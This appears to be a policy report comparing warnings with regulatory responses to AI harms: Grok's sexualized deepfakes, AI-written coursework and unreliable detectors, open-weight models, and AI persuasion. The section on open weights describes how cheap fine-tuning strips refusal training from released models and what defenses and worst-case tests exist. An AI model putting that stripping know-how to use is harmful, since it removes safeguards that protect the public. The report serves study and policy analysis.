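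Three groups tried to measure the scale. AI Forensics, a research group, looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81 percent presented as women, Computer Weekly reported. *The New York Times* counted 4.4 million Grok images over nine days and estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images over eleven days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The newspaper's total is lower than the center's partly because it counted only women.

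Vergnolle cites the last figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too definite. The figure is extrapolated from roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Also, not every sexualized picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. Still, even the newspaper's lower estimate works out at 200,000 sexualized images a day. At that rate, Grok produced more images in two hours than the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found on the whole open web in 2019.

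xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January X announced that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images even when users told it the subject had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) noted. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on pictures that were still available. The company had invested little in prevention. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the final quarter.

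Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok within days and restoring access some weeks later. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. The European Commission followed on January 26 and the British data-protection authority on February 3. None of the three inquiries has produced a quick result. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), updated on October 14, shows that after nine months Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission's inquiry was still open in December.

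These regulators already had rules to enforce. The British duty to protect users from illegal content, including intimate image abuse, had applied since March 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X had filed three such reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs new laws or should enforce the ones it has. Britain needed both new law and better enforcement. On February 3 Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app.

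### The new laws

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The Act immediately made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image, and copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the FTC, according to an agency notice reprinted in Hays Post (2026). The day after the removal duty began, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The Act does not punish someone who makes an image but doesn't publish it, and it does not ban the software used to make these images. The removal duty also helps only people who know that an image exists.

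In Britain, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and since February 6, 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask someone else to. This offence could apply to the person who types the request to Grok, but the police can enforce it only if they learn of the image, which may never leave that person's phone. In September Ofcom gave technology companies a few weeks to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

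Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned supplying or using an AI system that produces realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). General image generators may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

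NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had drawn 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. But the result shows the difficulty of enforcement, since a fine based on turnover does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad.

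*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points to another gap, the lack of a fixed EU deadline for removing an image. The United States and Britain now have a 48-hour rule. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, which gave them their headline figure of one in six women members. Most of these cases were search results left over from removed pages, or pages that put a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudification app, so the headline figure reflects how easily someone could make such an image more than how many exist. The audit found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, which is about 3 percent of the women in the Parliament.

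### Free speech and removal on request

Critics of the American removal duty, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry that platforms will delete lawful posts. A platform that leaves a reported image up too long risks a penalty from the FTC, while one that deletes a lawful picture risks almost nothing. With 48 hours to decide, the safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports. US copyright law has a similar removal system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither protection. Its exception for images of adults that are a matter of public concern applies to the criminal part of the law but not to the removal part. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated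 worse than I do online".

Supporters reply that the duty covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to ordinary criticism of a politician. The person making a request must sign it, identify the image and state in good faith that they did not consent. Supporters also argue that a slower procedure would be useless, because people copy such images within hours. That is a good reason to remove images first and check later, but it doesn't rule out a right of appeal, since the image could stay down while the platform considered the objection.

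Bans on tools can also block harmless uses, because software that can undress someone in an image can usually do many other things. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick, who has contempt for such apps and little sympathy for Musk, still called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. The European ban is less open to this criticism because it lets providers keep a general tool if they add safeguards.

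### Why it took more than seven years

Congress knew about deepfakes by December 2018, when Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious ones. The bill did not pass. In 2022 Congress gave people the right to sue anyone who disclosed their intimate images without consent, but the law did not clearly cover synthetic images. In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, lawmakers had recognized the threat but not prioritized it.

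Experts probably contributed to the delay by describing deepfakes chiefly as a danger to elections. This gave a Congress that disagreed about misinformation a reason to wait, and it drew attention away from the women in the videos. Most of the known victims were actresses and singers, many of them South Korean, and few were constituents of anyone in Congress. Many state laws on "revenge porn" also assumed a real picture of the victim's own body, and a 1996 federal statute protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Some states extended their laws to faked images, including Virginia in July 2019. Now 48 of the 50 states have laws on sexual deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a post by the face-recognition company CaraComp.

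The school cases made the problem a higher priority for Congress. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old victim in Aledo, Texas, could not get Snapchat to remove the pictures for months, and her family took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz. He introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and it became law eleven months after its introduction. Given that vote, organized opposition is unlikely to explain the earlier delay. Most of the delay came before anyone with enough influence took up the cause.

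If the federal Act had passed earlier, victims would have had a way to get images removed sooner. It might have done less to stop people making the images, because the Act does not cover the apps used to make them, and the EU's ban on those apps has so far closed few of them.

### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: December 2017, in Motherboard's article. Chesney and Citron's prediction that easy tools would spread came in July 2018.
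- *First working demonstration*: November 2017, on Reddit.
- *First documented harm*: November 2017, in the same videos.
- *First binding response in force*: May 19, 2025, when the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect. This is the federal date. Reddit's own ban came in February 2018 but applied to one website, and Virginia's law to one state.

The warning lead was about minus one month, meaning the warning came about a month after the harm began. The response lag was 90 months to the federal law, or 20 months to Virginia's law. For the harm to schoolchildren, the warning lead was 63 months, from Chesney and Citron's prediction to the cases in New Jersey and Texas, and the federal law followed 19 months after those cases.

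## Student essays written by AI

Teachers and education researchers began warning about AI-written coursework in January 2020. By October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, students were handing in essays written by language models. Few schools or universities had written any rules by the time ChatGPT made the problem obvious.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue any opening a user typed. In *OK, computer*, Otsuki (2020) described training it on 188 student papers about a single book from an anthropology course he taught. After about thirty minutes of training, it produced a four-paragraph essay with what looked like examples from the book. He would have failed the essay as it stood, but he thought slight revision could bring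 it up to a C. He expected such programs to produce C-grade essays within "a few years".

This was a specific warning with a rough date, which is more than Lyrebird gave for voice cloning. Otsuki thought that banning the software would be "a losing battle" because it was so easy to get, and that teachers could not prove who had written a text unless they had watched the student write it. He proposed instead teaching students to write with the tools and grading how well they used them.

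GPT-3, a much stronger model, followed in 2020. Times Higher Education's *Original essays written in seconds* told university staff that the model cost pennies to use and was already online. In a May 2022 essay, the education researcher Mike Sharples asked whether assignments that a machine could answer helped students to learn. The version reposted by LSE, *AI now writes essays* (2022), suggests peer assessment and "teachback", in which students explain the material to someone else. Sharples told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that teachers and policymakers would first say "we can't change anything" and then look for software to detect AI essays, which he thought unlikely to work. In August 2022, Education Week quoted an interviewee who wanted American school districts to "know this stuff is coming".

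Nothing indicates that the heads of large school systems read any of this, and for much of the period they were dealing with the pandemic. Some students were already using the tools. Harrison Dupré, in *Cheater Cheater Pumpkin Eater*, retold a Motherboard report about a student who did the homework he needed to learn from and used AI for the work he found "meaningless". AI Snake Oil's *Students are acing their homework by turning in machine-generated essays. Good* predicted that teachers would adapt as they had to the calculator, by moving arithmetic practice into the classroom and prohibiting calculators there.

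### New York City's ban

Los Angeles, the second-largest US school district, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, did the same that month at schools' request, according to Government Technology, and confirmed the block on January 3, 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. But the block applied only to the department's devices and networks, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Anyone with a phone or a home computer could still use ChatGPT for homework, where most of the cheating was likely to happen.

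New York City reversed its restriction on ChatGPT in schools on May 18. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, schools chancellor David Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers. He still defended the initial caution, noting that the city had only added ChatGPT to a list of sites, including YouTube and Netflix, that schools could ask to have unblocked. He promised teachers a toolkit and examples of good practice. The city released its first AI guidance for staff 34 months later.

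New York was not unusual. That same month, UN News' *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* reported on a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities. Fewer than 10 percent followed formal guidance on AI tools.

### Use and rules, 2023 to 2026

The best yearly record comes from Britain, where the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, surveyed more than 1,000 undergraduates for each of its last two reports. The table combines figures from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026).

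| Share of UK undergraduates who say | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have used AI to prepare assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| They have put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Their institution provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| Assessment has changed a lot because of AI | not comparable | 56% | 65% |

The most common use in the first row in 2026 was asking for an explanation of a concept, which few teachers would object to, so that row doesn't measure cheating. The second row is closer to what Otsuki had in mind. Its figure quadrupled in two years, although some courses now allow or require AI text. Universities responded, but in May 2026 two-fifths still had no publicly available AI policy, according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026). The share with a policy was lower worldwide.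 Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which 19 percent of higher education institutions had a formal policy.

American schools moved more slowly. The research organization RAND found that 18 percent of teachers were using AI in the fall of 2023. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* reported that district leaders interviewed that winter treated rules for students as secondary. Another RAND survey found that only 18 percent of principals reported any guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year. A year later, 54 percent of students used AI for schoolwork, while fewer than 40 percent of teachers knew of a school or district policy on AI and academic integrity. Most teachers who knew of a policy called it limited, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible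 AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

Between May and December 2025, the share of students from middle school through college who used AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, 2026). In December, only a third of middle and high school students said their school had a rule about it. The others said there was no rule, it depended on the teacher, or they didn't know (Prothero, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, 2026). By August 2026, 70 percent of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork (Common Sense Media, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, 2026).

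In a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers in early 2026, 82 percent had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work (Langreo, 2026, *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*). People often quote this larger figure to show a lack of rules, but it is only weak evidence about rules for student essays.

### The Reading experiment

Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested whether markers would notice AI answers, in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They invented 33 students and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write complete answers to unsupervised take-home exams. They submitted the answers in five undergraduate psychology modules, covering every year of the degree, and did not tell the markers.

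The markers raised no concern about 94 percent of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored half a degree class higher than real students' work. Scarfe and colleagues also calculated an 83.4 percent chance that a module's AI submissions would outscore the same number of randomly selected student submissions.

This was a small test in one subject at one university, and some of the students may have used AI too. A history essay based on particular documents might be harder to fake. In HEPI's 2026 survey, only 25 percent of arts and humanities students thought AI content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42 percent of all students. Still, Otsuki's forecast was right about the timing and too cautious about the grade, since less than four years after he predicted C-grade essays, AI work was getting higher marks than the average psychology student's.

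### Detectors and false accusations

Many institutions turned to detection software, as Sharples had predicted. A common kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is. It flags highly predictable text, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. But some people also write predictably, especially in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61 percent of them on average.

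OpenAI released its own AI-text detector in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. If a university used it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 26 of those and 81 of the others, so about three-quarters of the students whose essays were flagged would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

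A better detector would reduce false accusations but not eliminate them. Suppose one catches 80 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were written by AI, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag nine. If only 20 were, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about ten, so nearly two in five accusations would be false. An honest student who hands in 24 essays over a degree would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose writing resembles a machine's.

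A student accused of using AI can't easily rebut the accusation, because an AI detector gives only a score. A plagiarism checker shows the copied source, which anyone can compare with the essay. Some honest students therefore change how they write. One told HEPI about "avoiding certain words in essays" in case the software flagged them. In the 2026 survey, 42 percent of undergraduates said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Sixty-four percent of American high school students worried about being accused.

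### Changing the assessment

The alternative was to change what students had to do. During the pandemic, many universities had replaced supervised exams with papers that students completed at home within 24 hours. Some returned to exam halls once restrictions ended, so they had already made this change for reasons unrelated to AI. Those that kept the home format were running the kind of exam that the Reading team later tested.

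Aston University in Birmingham acted early. It gave all its staff an AI chatbot in 2023 and developed a basic AI course for them. Its students must now pass training in four skill areas, one of which includes AI, and each course adapts the training to its own subject. The council that sets common rules for Britain's exam boards also acted quickly. In March 2023 it told schools that teachers must not accept AI-written coursework as a pupil's own. It could act within months because a rule on authentic work already existed.

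In May 2026, Streator Township High School in Illinois still had no formal guidance on AI and was waiting for the state board of education, which had published none. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal, told Education Week that some teachers felt "a little bit lost". In Louisiana, where the state issued guidance in August 2024, a principal said that clear rules let teachers try things without asking permission. At least seven states now require districts to have an AI policy. Education Week (2025) also reported a gap by wealth, with RAND projecting that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by that fall, but only six in ten high-poverty ones.

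HEPI describes what Aston did but doesn't measure whether its students cheat less or learn more, so the case for acting early rests mainly on argument. Giving students AI tools is not enough. In a study of medical students that HEPI summarizes, those who used AI to diagnose virtual patients and got no feedback scored lowest of four groups and were the most confident. Those who had both AI and feedback from teachers did best.

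### The case for waiting

McGurk argued that his school was "better off waiting" than writing a policy and having to redo it. The record partly supports him. New York abandoned its ban within five months and OpenAI's detector lasted six months, so a school that had done nothing in early 2023 would have avoided both mistakes. Administrators were also dealing with staff shortages, learning loss and students' mental health.

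But New York's next attempt was unsuccessful despite the wait. In March 2026 the city published a "traffic light" system for rating the risk of AI uses, which left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026) noted that guidance on homework and academic integrity was still "under development". Parents objected, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On September 2 the city suspended generative AI use for one year for nearly 600,000 students through 8th grade. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) also announced limited trials for up to 50,000 high school students and a coalition to study the results. The same day, Los Angeles barred generative AI on its devices for all students, surprising even some district officials. After more than three years,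 both districts had returned to restrictions and given themselves a year to develop a lasting policy.

The argument for patience is strongest against measures that depend on a particular product, such as blocking a website or buying a detector. It is weaker against moving some graded writing into the classroom or asking students to explain their essays aloud. A school that had made either change in 2021 would have lost little if GPT-3 had turned out to be a dead end. Supervised writing does take up lessons and give students less chance to revise, and Otsuki considered revision to be 90 percent of writing. But teachers could have tried either change on one assignment without waiting for a state board.

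### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: January 2020, in Otsuki's article.
- *First working demonstration*: January 2020, in the same article, though his essay needed revision to pass.
- *First documented harm*: October 2022, in Motherboard's report on students who used AI for their homework. Futurism had already run a story about a graduate student who used a neural network to write his papers, so the practice is older.
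- *First binding response in force*: March 24, 2026, when New York City Public Schools (2026) released guidance that prohibited staff from using AI for grading and counseling, among other things. This is the city's date, and a generous one, because the city paused the guidance by June. The block of December 2022 restricted a network and gave teachers no rules for coursework.

The warning came 33 months ahead. New York took 41 months to respond, or 47 if the September moratorium counts as the first real rule. The response for British exam coursework took five months.

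## Safeguards that cheap retraining removes

Safeguards are the training and filters that make an AI model refuse harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon. In 2023, research groups reported that brief, cheap fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) could undo those refusals. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Cloned voices, deepfakes and AI-written student essays caused harm before any binding rule existed. For retraining, the European Union had a rule in force by August 2025, and nobody has yet traced a documented harm to it. But the rule applies mainly to developers, who can do little to protect a model after releasing it.

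### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text and picks up whatever facts and skills its training documents contain, including dangerous ones. Developers then use much smaller sets of examples and ratings to turn it into a useful assistant. It learns to refuse harmful requests only at this late stage, which leaves its knowledge largely unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described the effect of such late training as a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying capabilities.

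A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and correct a fault for everyone at once. If it publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), people can run the model on their own computers and leave out the filters. The company can't see what they do with it or make them install a correction.

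Developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science of AI risk that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Hosting websites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Users also don't need to know how to retrain a model, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and share the result. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, thousands of versions without safeguards are already available.

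Businesses can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for an ordinary purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists this among the risks of open release. The document is unusual because one of the two organizations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases powerful open-weight models itself. The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety.

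### The American decision to monitor

Less than a year after the 2023 findings, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the problem in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). The agency compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

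NTIA reasoned from marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If a model helps a criminal no more than a search engine does, removing its safeguards changes little. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify and admitting that it had "relatively little insight" into future models.

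NTIA considered the warning, weighed the evidence, and decided to wait. That was defensible for the models of 2024, provided that officials did the monitoring. The plan's weakness was that officials cannot effectively restrict a model already in circulation. If monitoring reveals that a released model is dangerous, they can use that finding only to decide about later models. To stop a dangerous release, someone would have to test the model beforehand and have the power to block it, and NTIA's advice gave nobody that power.

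### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and does not pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

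Someone who modifies a model rarely takes on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, that person becomes a provider only if the change uses more than one-third of the computing power of the original training. For a systemic-risk model whose original figure is unknown, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

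The EU's threshold is far more computing than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues subjected their own models to unusually heavy retraining, which still used only about one 1,800th as much text as the original training. Since the computing needed grows with the amount of text, the threshold is roughly 600 times higher than what they used. The Commission wanted to spare the many firms that adapt models for ordinary uses, and a lower threshold would hardly deter criminals, who would not file the required paperwork. But the high threshold leaves nearly all the responsibility with the original developer, who has to act before release.

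| Date | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for AI in listed high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

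The last two dates are the result of a delay. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the European standards bodies had missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for technical standards on high-risk systems (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission still had not requested technical standards for these models and was relying on a code of practice instead.

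The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in the week before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even a larger unit could not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so the unit's work on open models will matter most before release.

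### Defenses inside the model

Users can switch off any external filter, so a lasting defense has to be part of the model itself. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Brief retraining can bring back information that a model was only trained not to output, but adding information that was never in its training data is much harder.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filtering was meant to keep models from learning specialist biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final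 stage and kept those it judged harmless. This pipeline took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology and matched the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, each step a round of small adjustments to the weights. Existing defenses that developers add after training generally fail within several hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering outperformed those they tested by more than a factor of ten.

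This is the best measured result for any defense of open weights, but the models were small, and the tests measured only their knowledge of biology, which is just part of what an attacker would need. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool, though a person who can already find that information may gain little from the model. No combination of defenses in the study stopped every attack. Filtering is probably less suited to preventing hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write and repair software.

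Other researchers have tried to train finished models to resist tampering. During training, they simulate attempts to remove the safeguards and adjust the model so that the attempts fail. Results have been disappointing. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at other tasks. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make such defenses look more durable than they are. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio and colleagues listed how well these defenses work against real attackers as a key gap in the evidence.

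OpenAI took another approach in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Its researchers assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. It may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

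Testing the model with its refusals removed protects the public only if a bad result would stop the release, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The test also measures what skilled people could get out of the model in 2025, while the weights will remain available to people with better techniques. Still, it is the right kind of test for an open release, because the main danger comes from people who modify the model. A test with the refusals intact would have shown how the model behaves for users who don't modify it.

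### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have large benefits. Researchers can study their internal workings, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. People can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect, and security teams can use them to look for flaws in their own systems. Open-weight models also keep a few companies and countries from controlling the whole technology. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

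Supporters of openness can also point out that the added risk has seemed small when examined. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and OpenAI's worst-case test showed only a slight gain in biology. By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues saw broad agreement that people should judge open releases by their marginal risk.

However, small additions can accumulate, as the 2026 report warned. If each of ten releases raised the risk of a serious attack by 5 percent (an invented figure), no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise the risk by 63 percent. This can happen when developers compare a new model with other open models, as OpenAI did, because each release makes the next one look less significant.

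The argument from marginal risk is also weaker if open models are close behind the best closed ones. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) put the lag at less than a year. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, the public may have only months to prepare before an open model has the same ability, with safeguards that anyone can remove.

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, argued that cybersecurity could no longer count on even a six-month lag. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that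 American model had been considered too dangerous for general release. The chairs wrote that removing the safeguards from such an open-weight model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The chairs compared the situation to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove equipment from American networks. The chairs wrote that "the warning came early" but the response came "far too late".

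Most of the chairs' investigation concerned a different danger, American companies' dependence on Chinese models. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American program to build open-weight alternatives. A bill that advanced in Congress that September would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These measures might reduce dependence on China, but retraining can remove an American model's safeguards too. The chairs also found that much of the use of Chinese models was hard to track, more than two years after NTIA had recommended monitoring.

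A U.S. restriction on open weights in 2024, the main alternative to NTIA's policy, would have bound American developers but not Zhipu. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem countries share and warns against relying on prevention alone.

Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners and then more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. They also recommend stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Both measures are voluntary. A staged release only delays when people can remove the safeguards, but it gives software makers time to fix flaws that the model can find.

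### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: August 2023 at the latest, when Peter Henderson and colleagues published *Self-Destructing Models*, a conference paper on making harmful uses of such models more costly.
- *First working demonstration*: October 2023, the date of one of the early reports on fine-tuning that Tse and colleagues cite.
- *First documented harm*: none that anyone has traced to this cause. Attackers reportedly used a DeepSeek open-weight model in break-ins at South Korean banks in 2026, but that does not show that they had removed its safeguards or needed to.
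- *First binding response in force*: August 2, 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission could not impose fines under them until a year later.

Without a documented harm, the warning lead and response lag cannot be calculated. The rule came in August 2025, 22 months after the demonstration, so the lag will be negative if the first documented harm occurred after that date. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the developer has no record of a criminal running a retrained model on his own computer.

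## Chatbots that change people's minds

AI persuasion is harder to judge than student essays or retrained models, because most of the predicted harm did not follow when chatbots became persuasive. In 2026, researchers reported that chatbots had out-argued championship debaters in written conversations. Yet studies of the 2024 elections found far less AI influence than many commentators had warned of, and nobody has shown that a chatbot decided an election. It is therefore unclear whether institutions that did little about the danger were unprepared or right.

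### Forecasts from 2019 to 2023

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI published the other three in stages over nine months, which started a debate among researchers, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes. The company found minimal evidence of misuse during that time. The delay may have helped prevent it, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

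In May 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested GPT-3 as a propaganda writer in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They showed survey respondents five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

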